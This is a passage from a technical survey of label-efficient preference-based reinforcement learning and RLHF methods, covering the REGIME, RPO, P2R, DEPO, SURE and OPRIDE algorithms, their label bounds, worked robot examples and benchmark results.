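The algorithm treats each step h separately. It looks for two policies that would choose different actions in the states the first policy reaches at step h, and it measures their disagreement by the average difference in the features that earlier questions have covered least. The agent follows the first policy up to step h. Both policies then propose an action in the state it reaches, and a person says which is better. The learner fits the advantages to these answers by maximum likelihood. It needs no planning afterwards, because it can take the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state.

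The label count for each step is of order λκ_adv²B²R²H²d²/ε², again with a logarithm of 1/δ. λ only has to be 4R² here, and there are H steps, so the total grows with H³, compared with H⁵ for whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues present this version for known transitions and suggest using the same reward-free exploration when they are unknown.

The saving depends on whether the agent can recover from every mistake, because the worst mistake determines κ_adv. Far from the deadline, a bump against the wall reduces the total reward of the robot on the six-cell floor by only 0.5. If the robot is next to the goal with one step left, the same bump reduces it by 5, because the robot will never get the reward for arriving. One such situation is enough to raise κ_adv to at least 150.

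The questions are also harder to answer, because judging an advantage, like judging regret, requires knowing how the episode would continue under optimal play. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the advantages, rather than the reward, are linear in the features. Features that describe the reward well may not describe the advantages, which also depend on the layout of the environment. On the robot's floor, three features are enough to describe the reward, but the advantage of moving left depends on where the robot stands and how much time remains.

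### One collection for many tasks

Because REGIME picks its policies without using any reward, the same pairs of trajectories can serve several tasks, provided each task's reward is linear in the same features. A factory could record its robot arm once, then ask one group of people which recording in each pair shows more careful handling and another group which shows faster work. Each group's labels would give a separate set of reward weights, and the agent would plan for each set with the same learned transitions.

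In the example with r_max = 1, ten tasks would need about 500,000/ε² pairs of trajectories in total and 650/ε² labels per task. Under the bound in *Dueling RL*, learning the tasks one after another with its method would take about 5 million/ε² pairs and the same number of labels. For all ten guarantees to hold together with probability 1 − δ, each has to hold with probability 1 − δ/10, which adds only a logarithmic term to the label count.

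The older method's recordings are harder to reuse because it concentrates on policies that could still be the best for the current task. If an agent learned to be fast, for example, its recordings may lack careful but slow movements. REGIME doesn't concentrate on one task in this way, which makes its questions less informative about any one reward but its recordings more useful for learning the next.

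### Assumptions

The guarantee holds only if the features are known in advance and the reward is linear in them. Suppose the robot's engineer forgets to include the hot plate as a feature. In the remaining features, the detour differs from the straight route only by two extra steps, yet people still prefer the detour 73% of the time. The learner would therefore estimate that each extra step is worth +0.5, and the robot would delay reaching the goal. The coverage matrix cannot reveal this error because it contains only the listed features, and more labels would reinforce the error.

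For language models, the features sometimes come from the model itself. Zhang, Tang and colleagues average the model's internal activations over a response and project them to a fixed number of dimensions. They then use REGIME's coverage measure to encourage unusual responses. Their proof likewise assumes that the reward is linear in the features, which nobody can check by looking at the activations.

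The preference model also has to be correct, and this matters more because REGIME tends to choose lopsided comparisons. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, people will choose the bumps over the straight route about once in 20 answers instead of once in 1,100. A learner that fits the plain Bradley–Terry model to these answers would infer a difference in return of 2.9 when the true difference is 7. The error would be much smaller for close comparisons. With a true difference of 1, the learner would infer about 0.9.

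People may also judge trajectories by regret instead of return, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human labels this way. For the complete episodes that REGIME shows people, the two criteria can lead to different labels only if starting states or transitions are random, but REGIME's guarantee is meant to cover those cases too.

Zhan and colleagues report no experiments, so only their proof supports the saving in labels. PEBBLE, which they mention as a practical example, keeps asking people for labels during training, so its results don't show how well questions chosen in advance would work. A direct test would compare REGIME with a method that asks for labels in every round, allow both the same number of labels, and include tasks in which returns differ widely.

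## Alternating between exploration and labelling

REGIME chooses its questions by repeatedly searching for the least-covered pair of policies, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general. Later methods replace the search with steps that an agent can compute. Most also question people in several rounds instead of all at once.

### Why the best pair is hard to find

An agent that knows the reward can plan by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state separately. This is possible because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. REGIME instead maximises xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is quadratic in these frequencies, so the usefulness of an action in one state depends on what the policy does in other states, even states that never occur in the same episode.

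For example, suppose chance puts an agent in one of n rooms, where it presses a red or a blue button. An engineer has drawn lines between some of the rooms and defined one feature per line. For a line between rooms 1 and 2, the feature is +1 for red in room 1 or blue in room 2, −1 for blue in room 1 or red in room 2, and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value is 0 if the policy presses the same colour in both rooms, and 2/n or −2/n otherwise. The vector of expected features is therefore longest when the policy gives different colours to the two ends of as many lines as possible. Finding such a policy is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time, even though the agent knows all the transitions and acts only once per episode. REGIME would have to solve this problem in its first round, because the two policies that differ most are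 such a policy and the one that swaps its colours.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, met the same obstacle with a person who scores whole trajectories instead of comparing them. Their first algorithm looks for the policy with the largest sum of estimated value and uncertainty, which is again a convex function of the frequencies. Some deterministic policy always attains the maximum, but there are A^(SH) of them, or about 10³⁶ for the six-cell floor with its ten steps. (On that floor, an agent could list the few possible feature vectors instead. Larger environments seldom allow such a shortcut.)

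REGIME's bound on the number of labels would only double if its search always found a pair with at least half the largest value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x, rather than the best pair. A random choice of pair can serve a similar purpose.

### Sampling a reward instead of searching

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call their basic algorithm Randomized Preference Optimization, or RPO. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ to the labels collected so far.
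2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance w²Σ⁻¹, where w sets the width.
3. Train a policy for the sampled reward, using any reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and ask a person which trajectory is better.

Under the sampled weights, the difference in return between two policies has a standard deviation of w√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). The sampled returns therefore vary most for policies that earlier pairs cover poorly, and occasionally one of these policies has the highest return. Sampling can replace the intractable search because, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove, at least one draw in twelve, on average, is optimistic. In such a draw, the best policy's lead over the comparison policy is at least as large as under any reward that still seems plausible.

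The random weights have to differ from θ̂ by about √d times as much as the plausible ones do, which raises the label count by a factor of d. Sampling rewards has a similar drawback for Efroni and colleagues. With known transitions, it raises their bound on the total loss by a factor of √(SA), so reaching the same average loss on the six-cell floor takes 24 times as many episodes, but each episode needs only on the order of 16,000 arithmetic operations.

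In a second variant of RPO, the random weights have mean 0 instead of θ̂. The matrix Σ depends only on the trajectories, so the labels don't affect which policies the agent trains or which pairs it records. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe this variant with a question in every round, but people could just as well answer all the questions at the end. The variant therefore allows exploration and labelling to be fully separated, and it avoids the intractable search. It finds an ε-optimal policy with on the order of κd³/ε² labels, where κ again reflects how little an answer may reveal.

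Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare this bound with REGIME's number of trajectory pairs, but the bound is lower than REGIME's label count of κ²d²/ε² only if κ exceeds d. If κ is 22, for example, the bound is 4.4 times lower than the label count with d = 5 features but 2.3 times higher with d = 50.

The new bound also does not count the trajectories the agent needs to train a policy for each sampled reward. An agent that has already explored without a reward can plan for all the sampled rewards in its learned model, but an agent using the usual deep learning methods has to gather new experience in every round.

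Random rewards also work when no short list of features describes the environment. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) credit Wu and Sun with the first efficient method of this kind, published in 2023 for linear transitions. They extend the idea to rewards and transitions that need only be smooth functions of the state and action. The agent still gets one label per episode, and its average loss still goes to zero, but more slowly when the functions are less smooth. When their smoothness parameter is 2, halving the bound on the average loss takes about 4,000 times as many episodes. At 5, it takes about 13 times as many, compared with 4 times for linear rewards.

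### Waiting until the information has grown

The first variant of RPO, which centres its draws on θ̂, performs better while it learns but needs a steady supply of labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore propose a lazy version, LRPO-OD. The agent keeps drawing rewards around the same estimate and stores the resulting pairs without labelling them. For each stored pair, it adds xxᵀ to a running matrix. When the determinant of this matrix exceeds 1 + C times its value after the last labelling, the agent stops and asks for labels.

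The determinant is a natural measure of progress, because the volume of the region of plausible weights shrinks in proportion to one over its square root. It also limits the number of interruptions. Over T rounds there are at most

(d / log(1 + C)) × log(1 + TG²/(λd))

batches, where G bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector. With d = 5, C = 1 and G = λ = 1, this gives at most 55 batches in 10,000 rounds and 88 in a million. Raising C to 9 lowers the first figure to 16. The agent then works longer with outdated estimates, and the bound on the rounds needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 + C.

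LRPO-OD uses D-optimal design to select which questions from a batch to show people, choosing those that maximize the determinant. Finding the exact optimum is a hard combinatorial problem, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever pair raises the determinant most. This greedy rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain in the log-determinant. The algorithm stops when the selected questions are as informative as labelling every stored pair once.

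Suppose a batch for the household robot that fetches parcels and waters plants holds 99 pairs that compare fetching with watering and one that compares fetching with resting. If the matrix starts as the identity, labelling all 100 pairs gives it a determinant of 896. The greedy rule alternates between the two comparisons and passes 896 after 28 labels, 14 for each comparison. The theory treats these answers as independent, but one person would probably just repeat their first answer, so this reduction in labels requires 14 different people or 14 slightly different recordings.

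### A test with a pole on a cart

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. A program computed the preference labels from the simulator's reward. Each run had 30 rounds with five pairs of trajectories per round, so it used at most 150 labels. Over ten runs, all three versions of the algorithm reached returns competitive with those of an agent trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD had the highest returns and used the fewest labels.

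The agent trained on the true reward received 4,915,200 reward values, about 33,000 for every preference label given to the preference-based agents. But it made only 50 policy updates, while the preference-based agents made 30 in each of 30 rounds. If every update used the same amount of simulation, the preference-based agents needed 18 times as much experience. Using more experience to reduce the amount of feedback makes sense in a fast simulator, where a whole run took less than three minutes, but would be a poor choice on a physical robot.

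The variant centred on 0 behaved badly during training, as expected, but its final policies were also competitive. Since plain RPO ignores the labels when it collects pairs in this variant, the result suggests that asking for all the labels at the end can work on a small task. The experiments don't include a randomly exploring agent, so they can't show how much the sampled rewards contributed.

### How few labels can be enough

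Batching questions interrupts the labeller less often, but in the worst case it can't reduce the number of answers needed by much. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for single-step episodes. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation, picks two of A actions and decides whether to ask which is better. Any learner that keeps its total loss to order √(AT) in every environment needs on the order of T answers in some environment.

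In the hard case, the best action is better than the others by only √(A/T). With A = 10 actions and T = 100,000 rounds, this gap is 0.01, and a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers the best action 50.25% of the time. Detecting this gap takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 answers per action, or 100,000 in total. A learner that stops collecting answers earlier may lose 0.01 in every round, for a total loss of √(AT) = 1,000.

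The bound applies to learners whose losses count while they learn. It doesn't directly cover an agent that only has to produce a good policy at the end, although that agent also needs many answers to tell nearly equal options apart.

Most tasks are easier than the worst case. AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far and asks a question only when these functions give different best actions. If the best action always leads by at least Δ, the number of questions grows roughly as 1/Δ² and only logarithmically with T. AURORA doesn't require Δ as an input.

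For longer episodes, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per time step. The person says which action would leave them better off if they then took over. This is easier to judge than the advantage in Zhan and colleagues' questions about actions, which assumes optimal play from then on. The learner can outperform the person, who may recognise a better action than the one they would choose.

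### Asking only when the reward is uncertain

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) leaves exploration to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and uses an interface called P2R to supply its rewards from human comparisons. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, P2R checks all the reward functions that still fit people's earlier answers. If these functions all give nearly the same difference in reward between the trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory, P2R returns that difference without asking for a new comparison. Otherwise, people compare the two trajectories many times, and P2R calculates the difference from the share of answers in favour of each.

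Wang and colleagues require only that the learning algorithm tolerate small errors in its rewards. They prove that it then needs no more episodes than it would with a visible reward, and that the number of labels depends on the reward's complexity rather than on the number of episodes. They argue that learning the full reward first would be wasteful, because collecting suitable trajectories is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Jin and colleagues show that preparing for every possible reward can require an extra factor of S in trajectories. With P2R, people judge only what the algorithm encounters while learning a good policy.

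The labels can still outnumber the episodes. When there are finitely many states and actions and each question is about a single action, the bounds are of order H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² labels. For the six-cell floor, that means 24,000/ε² episodes and, even with κ at its minimum of 4, about 920,000/ε² labels. If three known features describe the reward, the label bound falls to about 14,000/ε².

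P2R's reference trajectory is a weakness because it comes from a random policy. If the robot's reference is ten bumps against the wall, people will almost always prefer the detour, and their answers hardly help P2R measure the difference in reward between the two. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues put P2R's label count at κ²d³/ε², which is κ times their own. P2R already collects its answers in a limited number of batches, each with many answers about a single pair, although they describe LRPO-OD as the first method of its kind that lets people answer in parallel.

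Wang and colleagues also propose P-OMLE, an algorithm that learns the transitions and the reward together. The number of labels it needs grows linearly with the complexity of the reward instead of cubically. But like the method in *Dueling RL*, it requests a label in every round, so the number of labels again grows with the complexity of the environment.

If preferences are circular, there is no reward to infer. For preferences that depend only on the final state, Wang and colleagues let two copies of a learning algorithm compete. After each episode, the copy with the preferred outcome gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. The copies approach a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The agents can't postpone labelling because the labels are their reward.

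### Language models and the responses they never write

If we treat a language model's whole response to a prompt as a single action, the response is a trajectory of one step. The model has no transitions to learn and could write any text, but it rarely writes responses it considers improbable. Suppose the starting model produces a really good response once in 10,000 attempts. If people compare 1,000 pairs of its responses, there is an 18% chance that even one of the 2,000 is really good. Training on a single batch from the starting model may therefore never reveal what people would like best.

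Many methods now train the model between batches, so that people compare its newer responses. They often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Training is meant to maximise the reward minus β times the log-ratio of the new model's probability π(y|x) for response y to the starting model's probability π₀(y|x). The optimal model satisfies

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

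where c(x) is the same for all responses to prompt x and cancels in comparisons. One can therefore insert the model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train it on the labels directly.

On its own, DPO explores only through random sampling of the model's responses. XPO and similar methods from 2024 add a bonus for the value that the best policy could achieve under the fitted reward. If several rewards explain the labels about equally well, training then favours the one with the highest achievable value. If that reward overrates some responses, the model writes them, people reject them, and the next fit corrects the error.

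Liang, Shu and colleagues had earlier tried a related bonus on robotics tasks in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained three reward models on the same labels and rewarded the agent for reaching states where the models disagreed. With 5,000 simulated labels, PEBBLE's success rate at unlocking a door was 80% with the bonus and 66% without it. The standard deviation over five runs was about 40 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. A similar bonus made almost no difference in UBP2 four years later.

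### Opponents of similar strength

SE-POPO was designed to address the problem of weak opponents, which a bonus doesn't solve. Suppose the opponent's responses are worth 0 and the best possible response is worth 10. A model whose responses are worth 7 wins 99.91% of comparisons, and one whose responses are worth 10 wins 99.995%. A shortfall of 3 units of reward changes the win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues trace the exponential dependence on the reward range to this conversion from win rates to rewards.

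A model whose responses have a reward of 1 wins only 73% of comparisons with the same opponent, so its shortfall is easy to detect. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds that of the opponent's response by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the range of rewards. Replacing the opponent in time therefore removes the exponential dependence. SE-POPO also replaces the bonus for high estimated reward with one for a high estimated win rate against the current opponent.

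After three rounds of training by Zhang and colleagues, the average reward on general prompts reached 0.21 when both responses came from the current model, but only −2.63 when one came from the previous round's model and the other from the starting model. This is some evidence that the choice of opponent matters, but the second arrangement changed the source of both responses, so using the starting model as a weak opponent may not explain the whole difference.

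### A bonus for unfamiliar comparisons

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DEPO, uses REGIME's coverage measure as a bonus. It adds a multiple of √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) to the estimated reward difference inside the logistic function, where ψ is the difference in features between two responses and V sums ψψᵀ over past comparisons. The bonus is larger in directions that past comparisons cover poorly, which makes the estimates there more optimistic.

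The table shows results after three rounds. The first column gives an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. The other columns give the share of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved at the first attempt. POPO is SE-POPO's method for a single opponent.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
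|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| DPO | 36.1% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The labels came from a reward model for general prompts and from test cases for code, not from people. DEPO's comparisons spread more evenly over the feature space than those of the other methods. But the benefit depends on the strength of the bonus. At a tenth of the chosen strength, DEPO did worse than plain DPO on all four measures that Zhang and colleagues report for this setting, and doubling the strength also removed the gain.

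The theory adds little support. The bound on DEPO's loss, measured in win rates, grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward, which is the problem that Chen and colleagues solved. Zhang and colleagues refine the bound for diverse data. If the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space to at least degree γ, the exploration term changes from d√T to √(dT/γ), apart from smaller terms. But they assume that ψ has length at most 1, so the coverage of all d directions adds up to at most 1. This means γ can't exceed 1/d, and the refined term is never smaller than the original.

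### One batch or several

A single batch saves time and leaves recordings that researchers can reuse for other tasks. If each batch takes a day to come back, the 55 batches in the LRPO-OD example take nearly two months.

When an agent explores without feedback, the labelling questions are less well targeted, and the agent may behave badly throughout exploration. Bad behaviour is harmless in a simulator but not in a recommendation system with real users.

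For language models, the extra rounds seem to matter more than DEPO's bonus. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, plain DPO's win rate on general prompts rose from 78.1% after one round to 91.2% after three, and the bonus added another 1.6 points. Each round brought new labels, so a larger first batch would probably have produced part of that rise. DEPO's measure of unfamiliarity needs no labels, so an engineer could use it to diversify a single batch, but all these tests used three rounds.

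Even a second batch could correct the worst choices of the first. On the six-cell floor, the learner would find out from a few labels that bumping into walls is bad, and could use the rest on the detour and the straight route.

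## Labelling part of a fixed collection of trajectories

A second batch of labels can correct a bad first choice only if the right trajectories exist. Sometimes it is impossible to record more, for example because the robot that produced the logs has been scrapped or the trial is over. The learner then has a fixed collection of unlabelled trajectories and a budget for labelling some of them. Computing a policy from such recordings alone is called offline reinforcement learning.

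The learner has to choose what to label, estimate the rewards of the rest, and keep errors in those estimates from making the policy worse. These tasks are connected because how useful a label is depends on how the learner estimates the missing rewards.

### Numbers and comparisons

Some methods for this setting collect numerical rewards rather than preferences. A numerical label gives the reward of one recorded step, such as 4.5 for the robot's move into the goal (5 minus the step penalty). In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) give drug discovery as an example of a problem where these labels are slow and expensive to obtain. A program can propose billions of molecules, but testing one in a laboratory takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

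Counts of numerical labels and preference labels aren't comparable. One exact numerical label gives the reward of a step, while under the Bradley–Terry model it takes about 400 preference labels to estimate a difference in return near zero with a standard error of 0.1. However, someone comparing two-second clips of a robot can usually say which was better, but not that a step was worth −0.5.

### Filling in zeros

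The simplest way to handle an unlabelled step is to treat its reward as zero. Chaudhari and colleagues take this rule from a 2022 paper by Tianhe Yu and colleagues. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) call the rule surprisingly effective, considering that it gives the learner wrong rewards.

A short calculation shows why it can work. Let r be the true reward and r̃ the filled-in one, and suppose that r̃ is never higher than r. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π under r, and J̃(π) for its expected return under r̃. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one the learner computes. Since J(π̂) is at least J̃(π̂),

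J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π̂)].

The second bracket is the error that the learner makes when it plans for r̃ from limited recordings. Zhang and colleagues bound this error by a quantity that depends on the recordings and not on the labels, so labelling more steps cannot make up for missing trajectories. The first bracket is the drop in the best policy's value when r̃ replaces r. If no true reward is negative, setting unlabelled rewards to zero never overstates them, and this drop equals the reward that the best policy earns on unlabelled steps. It is then enough to label the rewarded steps along the best policy's route and leave the rest at zero.

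On the six-cell floor, most rewards are negative. Suppose that labelling a cell reveals the reward of every move from it, and that the budget covers the starting cell and the top right cell. If the unlabelled rewards are set to zero, the detour has a calculated return of −0.5 + 0 + 0 + 4.5 = 4. Waiting in the two unlabelled cells of the top row doesn't reduce this return, so the robot may arrive on its tenth step, for a true return of 0 instead of 3. Filling in −2.5, the lowest reward of any move, prevents this. The detour's calculated return is then −1, any delay lowers it, and every other route has a lower return. However, the engineer has to know the lowest possible reward.

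Either rule can fail if the labels are badly chosen. If only the hot plate's cell is labelled, the label gives the reward for moving from there to the goal, which is 4.5. The penalty for stepping onto the plate belongs to the cell before it, which has no label, so the robot will cross the plate whether the engineer fills in 0 or −2.5.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested a cliff-walking task which, in its standard version, gives a reward of −1 for every step and −100 for falling off. Their results imply that labelling the best possible choice of 10% of the states leads to a return of −96, and labelling the best 70% leads to −66. The return reaches −13, that of the shortest safe route, only at 90%. The agent probably has little reason to hurry while it can wait in states whose rewards are unlabelled.

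### Pessimistic estimates

Zeros ignore what the labels say about similar steps. A reward model can pass that information on, but it will also make mistakes, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward will seek out the steps that the model overrates. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a method by Hao Hu and colleagues (2023) that makes the estimate deliberately low. For a reward that is linear in known features and never negative, it is

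r̃(s,a) = max{φ(s,a)·θ̂ − ασ(s,a), 0}, with σ(s,a) = √(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)).

θ̂ is a least-squares fit with a small penalty λ on large weights, Λ is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled steps, and α sets how cautious the learner is. The uncertainty σ has the same form as Wang and colleagues' exploration bonus. A learner with a fixed collection can't visit unfamiliar states, so it subtracts this term instead of adding it.

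If every state-action pair has its own feature, the method assigns zero to every unlabelled pair, because the pair's estimate starts at zero and stays there after the method subtracts ασ and sets negative values to zero. With shared features, a label also raises the estimates for similar steps, but by less when those estimates are more uncertain.

For a suitable α, the estimate is below the true reward everywhere with high probability, but by at most 2ασ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first bracket above is at most

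(2α/(1 − γ)) × √(average of σ² over the steps that the best policy takes).

If rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.99, returns can reach 100. With α = 1 and a typical σ of 0.1 along the best policy's route, the bound is 20. It doesn't matter how uncertain the learner is about steps that the best policy never takes, because pessimism keeps it from overvaluing them. The proof requires the transitions to be linear in the features too.

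### Which rewards to buy

Chaudhari and colleagues set the rewards of unlabelled states to zero and study which states to label. They assume the policy learner uses the rewards only once, so it can't fit a reward model. One of their rules samples states in proportion to how often they occur in the trajectories, and another samples all states equally. A third, called guided sampling, starts with frequently visited states and gradually shifts to states that lead directly to the state that currently looks most valuable.

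The table shows the average return of the resulting policies over 100 runs. The last column is the return for the best possible choice of states, derived from the gaps that Chaudhari and colleagues report.

| Environment | States labelled | By visits | Guided | Uniform | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 10% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Two rooms | 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Two rooms | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
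| Cliff | 30% | −463 | −370 | −1,275 | −84 |
| Cliff | 90% | −100 | −73 | −426 | −13 |

No rule is best in every case. On the cliff with 30% of the states labelled, a variant that samples the states the current policy visits achieved the best result, −93. It labels states where the agent is about to go, so the labels reveal the cliff.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the success of uniform sampling in the two rooms to the doorway between them, which the recordings rarely visit. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, a simpler explanation is that success depends on whether the sample includes the states next to the goal, which are also rare in the recordings. Labelling the doorway changes nothing, because its true reward is zero and missing rewards are filled in with zeros.

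They also tried choosing which states to label by how well the resulting policy performs. Checking every possible set is infeasible, because 25 labels among 50 states allow 126 trillion sets, which would take about 120,000 years at 2,000 evaluations a minute. A greedy rule adds one state at a time, always the one that most raises the learned policy's true return. It needs at most 1,250 evaluations in this example and came close to the best choice in most tests. But it requires measuring the true return of each candidate policy, for instance by deploying it, which a learner with a fixed collection usually can't do.

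The best sets include the goal first, then states along the best route. In environments with random transitions, they also include states beside the route, from which the agent has to return. Traps get labels early as well. Setting an unlabelled trap's reward to zero makes the trap look harmless and violates the condition that r̃ never exceeds r at that state.

### Uncertain steps on promising routes

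SURE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the numerical labels and fits the pessimistic reward model to them. By their bound, the ideal label reduces uncertainty on steps that the best policy takes. Nobody knows those steps in advance, so SURE guesses them from its current policy. After each label, it updates the reward model and the policy, and then picks the unlabelled step with the highest score

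ρ(s,a) × σ(s,a)²/(1 + σ(s,a)²).

The weight ρ is high if the current policy, starting from this step, tends to reach the steps that currently look most valuable. SURE measures this by comparing the features of those steps with the policy's feature vector, counted from the starting step. SURE also factors in how often similar behaviour occurs in the recordings, in case the current values are wrong.

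In small environments that satisfied all the assumptions, SURE needed 12 labels out of 4,096 recorded steps to reach 95% of the return that full labelling gives. Uniform sampling needed 36 labels in environments with 32 states and 132 in those with 48. A rule that calculated the exact reduction in uncertainty did no better than SURE's shortcut.

The next table gives the share of states that had to be labelled under each rule to reach the same 95% in three larger tasks: two mazes and a simulated running robot. The theory no longer applied because the learner had to learn the features itself. IDRL is an earlier method that chooses the queries that best distinguish between the candidate policies.

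| Task | Recorded steps | SURE | IDRL | Only uncertainty | Only promising routes | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2 million | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 4 million | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Running robot | 200,000 | 0.71% | 6.18% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing states to label by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing them at random, presumably because most of the uncertain places are far from any good route. The advantage can disappear when the target is less demanding. The running robot reached 80% of the full return with 0.30% of the states labelled under SURE and 0.36% under uniform sampling.

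The percentages are small because the collections are huge. In the large maze, SURE's 0.15% is about 6,000 labels, while uniform sampling needed about 115,000. If people could rate single steps as fast as Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips, one person would need five to eight hours to provide SURE's labels and four to seven days of continuous work to provide those for uniform sampling. These experiments used the true rewards as labels, and no human rater could be that exact.

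### Ten comparisons

In 2022, Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown published an early benchmark for choosing preference queries from a fixed collection. Its best-known rule is to train several reward models on the same labels and query the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *OPRIDE* that the predictions may differ most in states that no good policy visits.

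OPRIDE also trains several reward models, each on a different resampling of the labels. It then computes a value function V for each model from the recordings. For trajectories τ¹ and τ² and models i and j, it calculates

|(Vᵢ(τ¹) − Vⱼ(τ¹)) − (Vᵢ(τ²) − Vⱼ(τ²))|

and asks about the pair with the largest result. The models are then far apart on how much better one trajectory is than the other, and the answer should rule some of them out.

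Suppose that two models of the six-cell floor differ only in that the first penalises the hot plate by 2 and the second doesn't penalise it. If we take returns as the values, the detour is worth 3 and the ten bumps −5 under both models, while the straight route is worth 2 under the first and 4 under the second. Comparing the detour with the bumps scores 0, so OPRIDE won't select that pair. Comparing the detour with the straight route scores 2, and the answer is useful because the models predict opposite preferences. But comparing the straight route with the bumps also scores 2, although people would almost always choose the straight route under either model. The theoretical version of OPRIDE avoids such questions by considering only policies that could still be the best, but the practical version searches the whole collection.

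OPRIDE lowers the discount factor for the steps on which the value estimates vary most, to guard against overestimated rewards. If continuing from a state is estimated to be worth 10, it counts as 9.9 with a discount factor of 0.99 and as 7 with a factor of 0.7. Lowering the factor is cautious as long as rewards are positive, as Yang and colleagues assume. With a factor of 0.7, a continuation worth −10 would count as −7 and look better than it is.

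Each method received ten preference labels per task, on segments of 50 steps. Over ten simulated manipulation tasks, OPRIDE reached an average normalised score of 65.3, compared with 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for the disagreement rule of Shin and colleagues. However, OPRIDE's ten task scores as printed average 67.3. On tasks where a four-legged robot walks through mazes, OPRIDE's lead over IDRL was smaller, at 56.8 to 52.8.

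A further test on seven manipulation tasks separates the choice of questions from the protection against errors. These are averages over the seven tasks:

| Choice of questions | Protection against errors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Pessimistic model of Hu and colleagues | 46.6 |
| Random | Lower discount factor | 58.1 |
| Disagreement | Lower discount factor | 56.8 |
| OPRIDE | Lower discount factor | 83.5 |

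A standard reward model without either protection scored 45.8, so the pessimistic model hardly helped here, despite its guarantee. Choosing questions on which the reward models disagreed was no better than choosing them at random. OPRIDE's rule helped a lot, but two of the seven tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for about two thirds of its lead over random questions. Each score is an average over only five runs.

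Yang and colleagues also ran the same offline algorithm with every reward set to zero. On a pushing task it scored 57.5, almost as much as OPRIDE (59.1) and far more than IDRL (30.7) or the disagreement rule (10.6), so using ten labels badly can be worse than having none. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can do well without any reward if some of that behaviour is good. On the sweeping task, however, the labels clearly mattered, since OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the zero-reward run scored 29.0.

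### Getting the order of every pair right

A company training a language model may have a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses, and want a reward model that picks the better response to each prompt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that standard designs select the pair with the widest confidence interval for labelling, even when it is already clear which response is better.

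Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first interval is four times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the learner knows which response is better. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|,

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. It therefore asks about the second.

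How many labels the greedy rule saves depends on the particular pairs, and worst-case bounds don't show this. For example, d pairs might have nothing in common and all have a difference of 1, except for one with a small difference ε. Choosing by width alone then takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because it labels all pairs equally often until it has settled the hardest one. The greedy rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

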